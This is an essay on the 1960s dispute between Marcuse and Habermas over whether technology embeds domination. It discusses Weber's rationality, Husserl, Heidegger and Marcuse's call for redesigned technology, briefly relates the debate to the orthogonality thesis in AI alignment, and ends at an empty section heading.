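# Marcuse's call for a new technology and Habermas's reply

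## The 1960s exchange and the ideas it assumes

Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas were German philosophers who disagreed in the 1960s about whether a free society would need a different kind of technology. Marcuse thought it would, because the reasoning behind modern machines has the domination of people built into it. A society that wanted to end domination would therefore have to design its machines, and perhaps its science, around other ends from the start. Habermas replied in 1968 that goal-directed control of nature belongs to the human species as such, so no other kind of technology could replace the existing one. The dispute rests on an older question about whether the kind of reasoning that finds effective means can also settle which ends are worth pursuing.

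Both men belonged to the Frankfurt School, the circle of philosophers and sociologists around the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, led by Max Horkheimer and later by Theodor W. Adorno. Its members called their work critical theory, a study of society that also looks for what keeps people from living more freely. Marcuse (1898–1979) joined in the 1930s, fled the Nazis, and spent the rest of his career in the United States. There he became known as "the father of the New Left", the radical movement of the 1960s (Mackey 2001, *Herbert Marcuse*). Habermas was three decades younger. In 1954 he published an essay on Marx and the philosophy of technology that attracted Adorno's attention, according to Nicholls in *Jürgen Habermas (1929-2026)*. Two years later he was Adorno's assistant, and in 1964 he took over Horkheimer's chair. He died in Starnberg, near Munich, on 14 March 2026, aged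 96 (Renn 2026, *Jürgen Habermas*, an obituary for the Max Planck Society).

### Weber on efficiency and ends

The exchange began as an argument about the sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920). Weber saw the history of the West as a long process of rationalisation in law, music, administration and business, and he used the word "rational" in several senses. İnce (2026), in *Bilim, Teknik ve Rasyonalite Eleştirisi*, follows the sociologist Stephen Kalberg in distinguishing four. Practical rationality is the everyday pursuit of one's own interests, and theoretical rationality is the effort to understand the world through abstract concepts. Substantive rationality is acting from a settled value, such as equality or piety. Formal rationality, which matters most here, is calculable, rule-governed efficiency, judged without regard to the worth of the end.

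Weber's purest example of formal rationality was capital accounting. A firm that records every cost and return in money can compare two courses of action exactly, and the calculation is the same whether the firm makes bandages or artillery shells. An economy can therefore be highly rational in the formal sense and still do terrible things by any substantive standard. Kalberg also found practical, theoretical and substantive rationality in every civilisation, but formal rationality only in the industrialising West. If he read Weber rightly, formal rationality arose in a particular place and period, and a critic may reasonably ask whether there is an alternative to it.

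In his 1917 lecture "Science as a Vocation", Weber explained how this process changes people's picture of the world. He observed that tram passengers have no idea how the tram works unless they are physicists, whereas a Native American hunter understood his own tools far better. But the passengers believe that they could find out if they wished, and that no mysterious force makes the tram run. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. In his account, people can no longer find a purpose in a world explained this way.

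Science could not replace what had been lost. It can establish which means lead to a given end, what must be given up to use them and whether two ends conflict, but it cannot determine which end to choose. For Weber, medical knowledge can show how to keep a patient alive but not whether the life is worth prolonging. He concluded that scientists should keep their own value judgments out of their results, a demand usually called value-freedom. This demand applies to statements and the people who make them. Whether a machine can be free of values is a separate question, though both sides in the 1960s moved rather easily between the two ideas.

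### From the 1941 essay to the Heidelberg congress

Marcuse had earlier thought that machines were politically neutral. In *Some Social Implications of Modern Technology*, Marcuse (1941) distinguished technics, the apparatus of industry, transport and communication, from technology, the whole social process that includes the people who invent, direct and use the apparatus. He wrote, "Technics by itself can promote authoritarianism as well as liberty". His example was Nazi Germany, where a highly mechanised economy ran very efficiently in the service of terror and continued scarcity. He believed that under other management the same apparatus could shorten the working day and free people for pursuits of their own. He placed some hope in a public bureaucracy under democratic control, and he rejected calls for a return to the simple life because they taught people to distrust the instruments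 that could liberate them.

Marcuse was much gloomier about the habits of mind that grow up around the apparatus. He called them "technological rationality". This report uses the term technical rationality, meaning reasoning that treats things, and sometimes people, as material to be measured, predicted and controlled. Marcuse's example is a man driving to a distant place. The driver takes his route from the highway map, so towns and lakes become obstacles to bypass. Signs show him where to stop, and even where to park and admire the view. All of this really is for his comfort and safety, and he does best by following the directions. Nobody coerces him, and a driver who insisted on his freedom of action would merely be a crank. Marcuse thought people give up their independence in the same way, because complying is sensible, and keep only the freedom to choose the best means to a goal they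 did not set.

Editors who later reprinted the essay singled out its view of technique as politically neutral and its faith in democratic reform as anomalies beside Marcuse's better-known position. They were partly right, but he had already written in 1941 that the rationality of the machine process has "a definite social content", because the machines run by the laws of mass production for profit. He still blamed the social order in which the machines were used, and thought that technics would stop hampering people once it was free of that order. By 1964 he blamed technical reason itself.

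Habermas came across Marcuse in the summer of 1956, when the universities of Frankfurt and Heidelberg marked the centenary of Sigmund Freud's birth by inviting eleven scholars from abroad, Marcuse among them. Habermas had been at the institute for about two months. *Habermas' Critique of Marcuse and the Communicative Turn* (Iijima, 2025) reports that Horkheimer thought the institute's own radical journal of the 1930s a bad influence on junior staff, and that the full set was in a nailed-up crate in the cellar. Marcuse was part of that hidden past. Habermas covered the lectures for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* and ended his article by praising Marcuse's courage in releasing utopian energies at such a time. In his memoir, *Dual Layered Time*, he recalled of 1956, "Intellectually I entered a new universe". He may not have talked with Marcuse at any length that summer, since a letter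 he wrote in 1978 dates their first real conversation to a year later.

Marcuse set off the dispute eight years later with *Industrialisierung und Kapitalismus*, a paper he gave at the German Sociological Association's fifteenth congress, held in Heidelberg from 28 to 30 April 1964. The congress took place a week after the centenary of Weber's birth and was devoted entirely to him. Flohr (1964), in *Max Weber und die Soziologie heute*, lists the three main speakers as the American sociologist Talcott Parsons on value-freedom, the French political thinker Raymond Aron on power politics, and Marcuse on industrialisation and capitalism. Marcuse argued that Weber's supposedly formal reason was already a form of domination.

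The replies by Weippert, Bendix and colleagues, printed in *Diskussion zum Thema* (1965), were courteous but mostly hostile, and they anticipated much of what followed. Georg Weippert, who opened the discussion, singled out Marcuse's thesis that value-free science in practice leaves science free to accept binding values set from outside. Weippert objected that Weber was acknowledging a fact, not making a value judgement, when he accepted rationalisation or the nation state. But he made the large concession that accepting the present society is a value decision for anyone who believes a society can be fundamentally changed at any time. The dispute therefore depends largely on what can be changed, and Habermas attacked Marcuse on this point in 1968.

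Richard Behrendt, who worked on economic development, came closest to Habermas's later reply. He said that formal rationality is a method any effective economy needs, whatever its politics. His evidence was nearly fifty years of the Soviet Union, a non-capitalist society in which the need for calculation had still emerged, at least as a demand. He concluded that rationality would remain, and so would the problem of domination, the question of who sets the goals, who picks the means and who benefits. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Behrendt himself described the communist states as heirs of capitalism, experimenting with techniques inherited from it. If he was right, the two systems may be alike because they share an origin, not because every effective economy must work this way.

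Marcuse did not use this opening. He answered that he wished rationality *had* stayed, since what is now called rationality is either not yet rational or badly mixed with irrational elements. This does not rebut Behrendt, who meant calculation by the word, whereas Marcuse meant a fuller kind of reason that also judges ends. Marcuse could have granted Behrendt's claim about calculation without giving up his own.

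Reinhard Bendix, a sociologist who had emigrated to America, made the harshest attack. He called Marcuse's analysis an "empty utopia" that offered only negative criticism, and insisted on separating rationality as a scientific task from the historical conditions in which people came to practise it. If Weber's reason was "bourgeois", he asked, what was the critic's own social standpoint? He added that neither the origin nor the misuse of an idea proves anything about its worth. Otherwise one could blame Marx for Stalin's terror, which Bendix declined to do. Marcuse gladly accepted the word "utopia". He replied that, given the knowledge and wealth of modern societies, hardly anything could honestly be dismissed as utopian. He also insisted that critical thought had to be as scientific as the science it criticised.

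Flohr, reporting on the congress for a wider public, sided with Weber but suggested an alternative that he thought the speakers had neglected. A social science might openly declare its values and advise on practice, as the economist Gerhard Weisser proposed, while leaving every factual claim open to the ordinary tests. This would break Weber's rule but still satisfy the logic of science. The scientist would supply the values rather than derive them from the method. Marcuse wanted more than this, as he argued at length in *One-Dimensional Man*, published the same year.

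### The student movement and the birthday essay

Habermas also attended the Heidelberg meeting and spoke in one of the discussions, but he did not publish his answer until 1968. By then the argument had become politically charged. Relations between the Frankfurt professors and the student left had been worsening since May 1964. That month, as Leslie recounts in *Introduction to Adorno Marcuse Correspondence*, Adorno took legal action against members of a group called Subversive Aktion over mock "Wanted" notices. Habermas at first welcomed the student movement, expecting it to make universities more democratic. He changed his mind as parts of it moved towards rejecting existing institutions entirely and began to hint at violence.

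The quarrel became public in Hanover on 9 June 1967, a week after a policeman shot dead the student Benno Ohnesorg at a demonstration in West Berlin. After a fiery speech by the student leader Rudi Dutschke, Habermas accused him of "left fascism". Habermas later conceded that the phrase was "slightly out of place", according to PBS's *Influential German philosopher Jurgen Habermas dies at 96*, but he continued to criticize the radicals, and in June 1968 he attacked the "sham revolution" in a newspaper article.

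Marcuse went on supporting the students after Habermas had turned critical of them. The publisher's blurb on the mass-market paperback of *One-Dimensional Man* presented him as the prophet of the student revolutionaries. When Adorno called the police to clear students from the institute in January 1969, Marcuse wrote to him that if he had to choose between the police and left-wing students, he was with the students. He added that "left fascism" was a contradiction in terms.

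"Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" came between the Hanover speech and that letter. Habermas dedicated it to Marcuse for his seventieth birthday, 19 July 1968. The monthly *Merkur* ran a slightly shortened version in its July and August issues, and a book with the same title followed within the year. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, compared the printings and found that the magazine version had a question mark in its title, which the book dropped without comment. The book also dropped the magazine's subheadings, which outline the essay's path from Marcuse's critique of Weber and the idea of a new technology, through a distinction between work and interaction, to school and university students as a new source of protest.

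According to Iijima, Habermas feared that young militants would use Marcuse's books to justify rejecting everything that exists, so in the essay he tried to save the rest of Marcuse's theory by removing its most radical part, the hope for a new science and technology. Decent evidence supports this motive. In a newspaper piece published within a day or so of the birthday, Habermas complained of this use of Marcuse and traced it to Marcuse's habit of treating modern science as a historical "project" that another project could replace. Still, Bendix's 1964 warning applies here too. A wish to calm the students would explain why Habermas wrote when he did, but it would not show whether he was right about technology. The two men continued to argue amicably until at least 1977, when a conversation between them was recorded.

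### Three senses of "value-neutral"

Much of the difficulty of the exchange comes from the word "neutral", which can mean at least three things when applied to technology.

A device is *neutral in use* if it can serve opposed ends. A delivery van can carry insulin to a pharmacy or stolen goods to a warehouse equally well. Marcuse granted technics this kind of neutrality in 1941, and most tools have it to some degree.

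To call a device *neutral in design* is to make the stronger claim that technical criteria alone determine what the device is like. A kitchen worktop made of timber or stone could be almost any height, but the usual height suits a standing adult of average build. Somebody decided to build for that person rather than for a cook in a wheelchair. The worktop's design is therefore not neutral, although the worktop is still neutral in use, since one can prepare a meal or a poison on it equally well.

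*Neutral in form* means that goal-directed control of things has the same basic structure in every society. It is not a claim about any particular device. Someone hammering in a tent peg aims, strikes, checks whether the peg holds and corrects the next blow. A Bronze Age herdsman did the same, and a camper in any future society would too.

Whether an object is neutral can depend on whether we consider its use, its design or its form. Marcuse's highway is neutral in use because it carries both ambulances and army convoys. Its route and signs favour some travellers and businesses over others, so it is not neutral in design. The surveyors who laid it out worked by measurement, trial and correction, much as Roman road builders did, which is some evidence for neutrality in form.

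Marcuse and Habermas often argue past each other because they mean different things by neutrality. Habermas in 1968 defends neutrality in form. Marcuse's best examples count against neutrality in design, although his conclusions sometimes extend to form. Habermas could be right about form and Marcuse about design, because even if all human beings control things in the same basic way, it does not follow that efficiency dictates the height of a worktop or the layout of a factory. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, a former student of Marcuse's, attributes part of the confusion to Marcuse's style. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg argues that when Marcuse calls science "political", he makes the sound point that one can understand science only within the society where it functions, but blurs the difference between science and politics.

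Design received the least attention, though the two positions might have met there. Voskuhl points out that Habermas's picture of science was at least two generations out of date when he wrote, and that his essay never became part of a sustained exchange with the history and sociology of science then developing in the English-speaking world. Researchers in those fields later studied particular machines to find out who had made which design decisions.

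### The question for artificial intelligence

The same uncertainty about where values come in has returned with AI. Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue ends that people would endorse. One reason to think it difficult is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A system might be better than any human at chemistry or strategy and have no final goal except to increase the number of paper clips. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a more capable system to behave better, and its makers have to supply the values. If it is false, and reasoning well enough tends to lead to good ends, alignment might require less work. The exchange between Marcuse and Habermas bears on whether values can belong to intelligence itself or someone must supply them from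 outside.

The orthogonality thesis resembles Weber's view of science, but Weber claimed that no amount of science can show an end to be the right one, whereas Bostrom's claim is about which minds are possible. Someone could reject Weber's claim, and believe that careful reasoning does lead to the right ends, but still accept that an engineer could build a very capable system that never reasons about its ends. The word "outside" is also ambiguous. Habermas kept the choice of ends out of technical reasoning, as Weber had kept it out of science, but he thought people could reason about ends together, by argument, rather than leave them to taste or faith. So for him, values might come from outside the machine's kind of reasoning and still come from reason.

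## Marcuse on how domination enters technical reason

In 1964 Marcuse argued in two places that domination belongs to technical reason from the start, even if nobody misuses a machine. His Heidelberg paper began with Weber's economics and looked at how firms keep accounts and hire labour. He tried to show that the calculation Weber called purely formal already contains the rule of owners over workers. In the sixth chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*, Marcuse (1964) argued that something similar is true of physics, in the way scientists conceive of matter, long before anyone applies it.

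### Calculation and the hired worker

Marcuse revised the Heidelberg paper in 1965, and the English translation followed in Marcuse's *Negations* (1968). He took aim at Weber's definition of formal rationality, which mentions neither profit nor owners nor wages. Marcuse argued that Weber brought them in anyway:

1. An economy is formally rational to the degree that people in it calculate, whatever they are calculating for.
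2. By that measure a fully planned economy should be more rational than a capitalist one, because private firms and free markets limit what anyone can calculate.
3. Weber nevertheless called planning a step backwards, or unrealistic. He thought that modern industry separates workers from the means of production (the machines, materials and buildings they work with) and needs a private entrepreneur in charge.
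4. Private enterprise and propertyless labour are historical facts, which nobody could deduce from the idea of calculation.
5. Weber therefore built a particular form of rule into a concept that he presented as empty.
6. Calculation cannot supply its own ends, so whoever controls the apparatus supplies them.
7. Technical reason, as it exists under capitalism, is therefore also political reason.

Weber acknowledged that people without property normally work because they and their dependants would otherwise risk going without any provision. Marcuse commented that hunger had become part of how a rational system works. Weber also treated factory discipline as the model for industrial society in general and expected socialism to keep it. Somebody would still have to direct the new economy, and he asked who that would be. Marcuse thought Weber was mistaking the arrangements of one period for fate,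 and wrote of any such fate that "inasmuch as it has become a fate it can also be abolished". Vasconcellos (2018), in *Marcuse crítico de Weber*, stresses that on Marcuse's reading Weber's bias came from the society he was describing, which presented its own arrangements as neutral, and not simply from carelessness.

The comparison with a planned economy is open to doubt. Weber had an economic reason for his view as well as a technical one. Exact calculation in money needs prices, and prices come from competition. Marcuse quotes his remark that capital accounting "presupposes the struggle of man with man" and reads it as an admission of inhumanity, but Weber was also explaining where the numbers come from. A planner with complete authority over the steel industry may still have no way of telling what a tonne of steel is worth. But Marcuse could drop the comparison and keep most of his argument.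 If exact accounting does require private owners and a labour market, then formal rationality depends on social conditions, and people can ask whether getting rid of them would be worth a little less exactness.

A concession later in the essay does more damage to Marcuse's argument. Marcuse says that Weber "rightly" saw a technical necessity in the separation of workers from the means of production. He presumably means that a steelworker cannot individually own a blast furnace, as a weaver might once have owned a loom. This doesn't determine who should give the orders at the furnace, and Marcuse agrees that the separation may be necessary but the bondage that goes with it is not. Yet if the furnace requires only that many people work together, the owner's domination seems to be added to the technology rather than built into it.

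Marcuse's remarks on bureaucracy are better supported. Weber admired the trained official for precision and dependability, and called bureaucratic rule domination through knowledge. But the official does not decide what the office is for, and Marcuse insisted that "there is no such thing as a means 'as such'". Weber himself had observed that the person at the top is never purely an official, and that an entrepreneur needs no more specialist training than a monarch does. A more efficient apparatus is therefore more useful to whoever controls it, and Marcuse thought it no accident that Weber's account of rational administration ends with the charismatic leader, whom people obey for his personal gifts.

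This is a good argument about an institution. A wage contract puts one person under another's orders, and calling the arrangement efficient does not change that. But technical reason also includes how an engineer calculates the thickness of a boiler wall, and Marcuse's argument does not show that domination shapes such calculations. He simply asserts that the purposes of domination "enter the very construction of the technical apparatus". The only machine he discusses at any length in the essay is the computer, and he describes how managers and politicians use it, not how it was built.

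### From physics to politics

In *One-Dimensional Man* Marcuse tried to get underneath the boiler, so to speak, to the science that engineers use. The argument of the sixth chapter runs roughly as follows:

1. Since Galileo, scientists have described nature through quantities and mathematical laws, and have stopped asking what things are for.
2. Matter without a purpose of its own is material that people can use for any purpose.
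3. This openness to any purpose is itself a definite trait, a "positive character", and it suits some societies better than others.
4. It suits a society organised for control, in which employers deal with people as units of labour, measured in time.
5. Scientists approach nature as something to control before anyone has built a particular machine. Marcuse calls this prior outlook the "technological a priori".
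6. People who transform nature also transform human life, because their machines come out of a society and go back to work in it.
7. The technological a priori is therefore also a political one.

"A priori" is Immanuel Kant's term for what people bring to experience, as opposed to what they learn from it. A follower of Aristotle could say that a stone falls because it belongs at the centre of the world, whereas Galileo measured how far it falls in each interval of time. People can use his law equally well to aim a cannon or to design a safer scaffold. Marcuse agreed that pure science prescribes no practical ends, which most people would call neutrality, but he denied that this made it socially innocent. Money is roughly comparable, since it can buy a prayer book or a pistol, but a society in which everything has a price is still a particular kind of society, one that benefits some people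 more than others.

In a footnote, Marcuse denied that physicists design their concepts as tools. He suggested that it might be clearer to speak of an "instrumentalist horizon", the background against which a physicist sees anything at all. A physicist might care only about the truth and still work within that horizon. Diaries showing that scientists were disinterested would therefore not count against Marcuse's claim, but this also makes the claim harder to check.

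Marcuse argued that once only measurable things count as objective, peace and justice become matters of preference. People may honour them more than ever as ideals, but in the real business of life the ideals count for less "the higher they are elevated above reality". Weber had also separated facts from ends, and thought that honesty required it. Marcuse objected that the existing order gains when everyone accepts this separation, because it has little to fear from critics whose standards are officially a matter of taste.

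### What Marcuse took from Husserl and Heidegger

Marcuse needed a reason to believe that an outlook comes before the science, and he found it in two non-Marxist philosophers. One was Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. In his last work, *The Crisis of European Sciences*, Husserl asked how mathematical physics had grown out of the "lifeworld", his name for the world in which people live and act before they theorise about it. He suggested that surveyors found certain shapes let them measure land and compare the results. Geometers idealised these shapes into lines more exact than any boundary in a field, and Galileo extended the method to nature as a whole. The resulting formulas let people predict what will happen, which they had always wanted to do for practical purposes. Later scientists forgot that the method began in surveying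 and took the mathematical picture for nature itself.

According to Lotz (2026), in *The origin of one‑dimensionality*, Marcuse's use of Husserl depends on a difference between generalising and formalising that almost everyone else in the Frankfurt School missed. One can generalise from this desk to desks, then to furniture, then to manufactured objects, and each step keeps some of the desk's properties. Formalising instead replaces the desk with an "x" that could be anything. Nothing about an x resists a use or makes one improper, which helps to explain how formalised nature could seem open to any end. Lotz also quotes a comment on Marcuse's work by the philosopher Aron Gurwitsch, who pointed out that Galileo assumed the mathematical character of nature rather than inferring it from his results, and then had to develop a physics that would justify the assumption.

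Husserl worried that a theory had hidden the everyday world from view. Marcuse had to stretch Husserl's text to turn this worry into a charge against a society. Husserl had written that the world of practical life keeps its essential structure however much mathematics people apply to it. Marcuse took this to mean that science extends and secures the existing way of life but contains no picture of different relations among people, or between people and nature. He granted that this was a "possible overinterpretation". It surely is one, since a claim about how people continue to perceive causes implies nothing about whether they could divide work and power differently.

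In *On Science and Phenomenology*, a paper on Husserl's *Crisis*, Marcuse (1965) described Husserl's method as therapeutic because it aims to uncover the lifeworld behind the concepts of science. But he complained that Husserl had merely replaced pure science with pure philosophy as the final authority. He said that reality is the work of people who act as well as think.

Marcuse, who had studied with Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) in Freiburg from 1928, took from him the idea that the outlook behind modern technology comes before the machines. He quotes Heidegger as saying that modern man takes the whole of Being as raw material for production, and that machinery is "merely an adequate instrument" for carrying this out. Feenberg's *Critical Theory of Technology* describes Heidegger as treating this outlook as a destiny that spreads through all of society and from which people can only retreat.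 On this view, a change of government or ownership would make no difference. Marcuse wanted to keep Heidegger's diagnosis without accepting his fatalism. He had broken with Heidegger over National Socialism, and Abromeit's *Left Heideggerianism or Phenomenological Marxism* identifies *One-Dimensional Man* as the only major work Marcuse published after 1934 that refers to him explicitly.

### The computer that serves either side

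Marcuse himself raised the objection that technology is neutral. He wrote that a computer can serve a capitalist or a socialist administration equally well, and that a cyclotron (an early type of particle accelerator) can be as efficient a tool for a war party as for a peace party. He did not dispute that the computer is neutral in use.

In his reply, Marcuse moved from the single machine to the society around it. He recalled Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. He noted that Marxists had since corrected this by insisting that the way a society organises production matters more than its equipment. He qualified their correction by arguing that when technics becomes "the universal form of material production", it marks out an entire culture, or what he called a "world".

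Suppose that a ministry in Moscow and a car company in Detroit had bought the same model of computer in 1964, the ministry to set quotas and the company to set prices. They disagree about who should own the factories, but both have turned the people below them into records for a machine to sort, and in both a few people at the top choose the purpose of the sorting. The computer works equally well for both because it suits what they have in common. Marcuse thought they had a great deal in common, and remarked in the Weber essay that the East, in the name of socialism, had developed Western rationality in its extreme form. He also wrote there that computers "calculate everything, no matter what the purpose", and called this the triumph of formal rationality. Defenders of the computer cite the same ability to serve any purpose as proof that it is harmless.

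This is a fair answer to his own example, in which both users are administrations. Other examples are harder for him. An astronomer can use the computer to predict the return of a comet, and the members of a housing co-operative can use it to draw up a cleaning rota they have all voted for. If Marcuse counted the rota as domination, he would be applying the word to any orderly arrangement. If he did not, then people can use the computer without dominating anyone, and the politics would seem to lie in the ministry and the car company. He might say that the co-operative is an exception in a world that runs on other principles, which is probably true. But he would then need to explain how science helped to make the world that way, and how a different science would have made it otherwise.

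### Whether a match shows dependence

So far Marcuse has shown at most that scientific method and social control resemble each other. Both involve abstracting from individual qualities, measuring what is left and predicting how it will behave. Marcuse saw the difficulty and asked whether there was a causal connection between the measurement of nature and the measurement of labour, or whether it was "simply the work of sociological hindsight". He answered by restating that scientific concepts are instrumental in their inner form. A few paragraphs later he admitted that this, even if granted, "would not yet establish the sociological validity of the scientific project". He also said he was not concerned with how scientific and social rationality were related at the beginning of the modern period, which is where a historian would look for a cause.

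The resemblance could have several causes. Rulers and merchants may have encouraged profitable inquiry. Managers may have learned from physics to think in measurable units. Both habits may come from something older, such as trade in money. Or there may be no special tie. Anyone who wants to control something has to predict what it will do, so a reliable method of prediction is useful to a tyrant and a nurse alike. Marcuse says little to rule out this last explanation, which would do the most damage to his argument, because science would then suit a society organised for control without depending on it.

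Marcuse's main historical evidence is a remark about Galileo. The stars were the same in antiquity, he says, but a different social reality opened a new direction for observing them. This plausibly explains why people started looking, but it explains much less about what they found. He also exempted particular statements about matter and energy from his criticism and conceded that contemporary science has "immensely greater objective validity" than earlier science. If treating nature as measurable has worked so well, part of the explanation must be what nature is like. In a related point about genetic engineering, Lotz says that biologists can redesign plants because people's thinking has changed, but also because plants really are open to manipulation.

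Husserl's example of surveying does not support Marcuse's argument either, and may even count against it. People measured fields in ancient Egypt, long before factories or a general market in labour existed. Surveying links geometry to a practical interest in measuring, but not to capitalism. One can accept this link and still explain it by something other than society. The psychologist Jean Piaget, for example, derived it from inherited patterns of action, an account that Marcuse rejected.

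Marcuse had a much better case for a different connection between domination and technical reason. In an industrial society, nearly everyone depends on a productive apparatus that makes life longer and more comfortable, so those who direct the apparatus can also direct the people who depend on it. Their orders look like technical requirements. A worker who resists the pace of the line seems to be objecting to the machine, and the interests of the people who set the pace are hidden. A sociologist could look for this mechanism in a particular factory or town. But it does not depend on Galileo's concept of matter. People could become just as dependent on an irrigation system whose builders had never heard of a mathematical law of nature, and whoever controlled the sluices could still present their orders as technical necessities.

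### This science or all mastery

Marcuse's claim also shifts between two readings. On the historical reading, domination belongs to this science in this society. Marcuse calls Galilean science "a specific, socio-historical project", which implies that other projects are possible. In the Weber essay, he says that technical reason "can be changed in its very structure". On the essential reading, domination belongs to any mastery of anything. Marcuse states this most plainly in the same chapter as his remark about Galilean science: "Reason, as conceptual thought and behavior, is necessarily mastery, domination." He explains that bringing a particular case under a general concept already gives us power over it.

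These cannot both explain why modern technology dominates people. If the essential reading is right, a doctor who recognises a rash as measles dominates something, and so did every Greek physician who made a diagnosis. No society that uses concepts could avoid domination. Marcuse partly retreated from this by adding that different kinds of logic develop differently, and that all of them developed within a history of domination. But the argument relies on a word that can mean either mastering a case, which is understanding it well enough to act on it, or dominating a person, as a slave-owner does, by making that person serve one's own purposes. The doctor masters the case for the patient's sake.

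The readings appear close together in the Weber essay. Marcuse first blames Weber for confusing technical reason with capitalist reason. He says that the reason of domination builds Weber's "shell of bondage", whereas technical reason, once fully developed, "can well become the instrument for the liberation of man". In the next paragraph he suggests that the concept of technical reason may itself be ideological, and declares: "Not only the application of technology but technology itself is domination". He later returns to liberation. In the closing passage, which Vasconcellos quotes at length, automation turns the separation of workers from their machines into the separation of people from necessary labour. The machinery that served domination would then help people escape it, which makes most sense if the historical reading is right.

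Feenberg traces the wavering to two sources. Marcuse learned from Marx how capitalists adapt science and technology to their needs, and concluded that technical progress could benefit everyone once it was free of capitalism. A line of thought closer to Heidegger gave him the idea that technical reason suits domination "not just under capitalism, but essentially, in itself". Feenberg calls this second strand ontological, because it concerns what technical reason is in every society. He points out that the two strands led Marcuse to call technology "the great vehicle of reification", the process by which relations between people come to look like relations between things, but also to call science and technology "the great vehicles of liberation". Marcuse wanted, in Feenberg's view, to criticize technology as severely as possible without siding with the machine-breakers, and he probably never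 reconciled the two strands.

Feenberg reports that the sociologist Joachim Bergmann raised a related objection. Marcuse believed that capitalism represses what technology could do for people. But measuring that repression requires comparing what existing machines do with what the same technical powers could do outside capitalism, and this comparison seems to assume that the powers are neutral. *Mediation is Message* describes a similar tension in Marcuse's view of science. He called for a science that would treat nature as a subject but rejected any return to the qualitative physics of earlier ages, so it remains unclear what the reform would involve.

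Abromeit thinks that Feenberg gives Heidegger too much credit. He argues that Marcuse was always a Marxist and used Husserl and, to a lesser extent, Heidegger to sharpen a theory he already had. The dates support this reading, since Marcuse wrote nothing about technology while he was close to Heidegger and took up the subject in 1941 as a question about large corporations and state power. In 1955 and again in 1958, Marcuse returned to the hope that machines would free people from toil, which comes from Marx's notebooks of the 1850s and has no counterpart in Heidegger. Abromeit therefore considers the phrase "technological a priori" potentially misleading. It suggests something outside history, although Marcuse spends most of the chapter arguing that the bias of science has social and historical origins.

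Abromeit's account is persuasive as a summary of Marcuse's career, but some of his evidence from the chapter is weaker than he makes it look. He relies on the statement that "the social mode of production, not technics is the basic historical factor", but Marcuse is reporting Marxian theory there, and his next sentence begins with "However". Abromeit also quotes the phrase "subverts the idea of Reason" as if it described a society under technical rationality, when in the original it describes "the rational society", the free one that Marcuse hoped for. Marcuse was evidently prepared to depart further from the ordinary Marxist view, and from the rationalist tradition, than Abromeit allows.

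Even so, the historical reading is the better one to defend, because it leaves Marcuse something to propose. It does require him to show how social control got into the methods of science, and he said outright that he was not writing that history. The essential reading requires no such history, since it treats all conceptual thought as domination. But then the scientists of a free society would also dominate nature whenever they classified anything, and a new technology could not end that domination.

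## Marcuse's proposal to design liberated ends into technology

Marcuse argued in the ninth chapter of *One-Dimensional Man*, "The Catastrophe of Liberation", that if domination entered technical reason through a particular kind of society, people in another kind could build their machines differently. The catastrophe he meant was the end of the existing direction of technical progress and the start of a new one. One of the chapter's first examples is a ride in a new car. Marcuse enjoys its shine and power, then reflects that the beauty is cheap, the power unnecessary and the size idiotic, and that he will not find a parking place. The big manufacturers have decided how the car looks, how well it runs and how soon it wears out. He feels cheated, because somebody could make a better car for less money. The feeling passes when he tells himself that the other fellow has to live too.

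### From the end of toil to a different machine

Marcuse started by supposing that industry, on its existing course, would eventually mechanise all the labour that society needs but that stunts the people who do it. More mechanisation would then bring no further gain of the same kind. People would have free time and enough to live on, and could ask what the machinery was for. Marcuse took his answer from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who had written that the function of reason is to promote "the art of life".

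For most of history, questions about the good life have belonged to metaphysics, where no observation could settle them. Marcuse thought this was due to historical conditions. People could confirm scientists' abstractions by using them to change the world, but philosophers' ideas of the good life presupposed a freedom from toil and poverty that hardly anyone had. Nobody in ancient Athens, for example, could test a description of permanent peace. Marcuse argued that "the metaphysical tends to become physical" as industry brings such conditions within reach and people can find out which of these ideas would work.

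Engineers could then turn values into technical tasks. The new ends would operate in the construction of the machinery, "not only in its utilization". The new technology would depend on the existing "technical base", which had already reduced toil, and people would rebuild that base for different ends. Marcuse did not want to scrap industry, and he insisted that he was not asking for a revival of spiritual values to supplement it.

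Marcuse gives too little support for moving from the claim that technology makes liberated ends attainable to the claim that those ends must be built into it. If automation made a fifteen-hour working week possible, people could work those hours using the same machines. To show that they needed different ones, Marcuse would have to show that something in the present machines stood in the way. His example of the car partly does this. If manufacturers design a car to wear out quickly, the design itself creates the extra work of replacing it, and owners cannot eliminate that work by driving more carefully.

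### Measuring freedom from want

Physicists had long expressed colour and sound as quantities, and Marcuse thought that science would go on to "the quantification of values". One of his two examples is the least labour with which a society could satisfy the vital needs of all its members, provided that it uses its available resources for this purpose, without restriction by other interests, and still accumulates the capital it needs to develop. The other is how much care it could provide, on the same conditions, for the ill, the infirm and the aged. He described the results as measures of possible freedom from want and freedom from fear.

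Suppose a town council does the second sum for 900 elderly residents who each need two hours of help a day, or 1,800 hours in total. A carer can spend six hours a day with clients, so the town needs 300 carers on duty. It has 240, a fifth too few. Nearly everybody agrees that the old deserve care, but knowing the size of the shortfall makes it harder to agree and still do nothing. Anyone who says the town cannot do better must explain what it is doing with the money and people it would need for the other 60 carers. Marcuse made the same point when he wrote of "definable political obstacles".

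However, the sum starts from two hours per person, a number somebody chose by deciding that the residents need washing, feeding and perhaps half an hour of conversation. Marcuse himself held that human needs above the animal level change with history and that a free society would have different ones, so "vital needs" is the hardest term in his formula. He also moves too quickly from care to fear, since a man may have an excellent nurse and still lie awake terrified. Marcuse shows only how to measure how far a society achieves an end it has already adopted. Weber could have accepted this, because he thought science could tell people what they would have to give up to achieve their ends. The measurement is still useful, because engineers cannot design for "care of the old" until someone has turned it into a definite requirement.

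### Simondon and the two kinds of mastery

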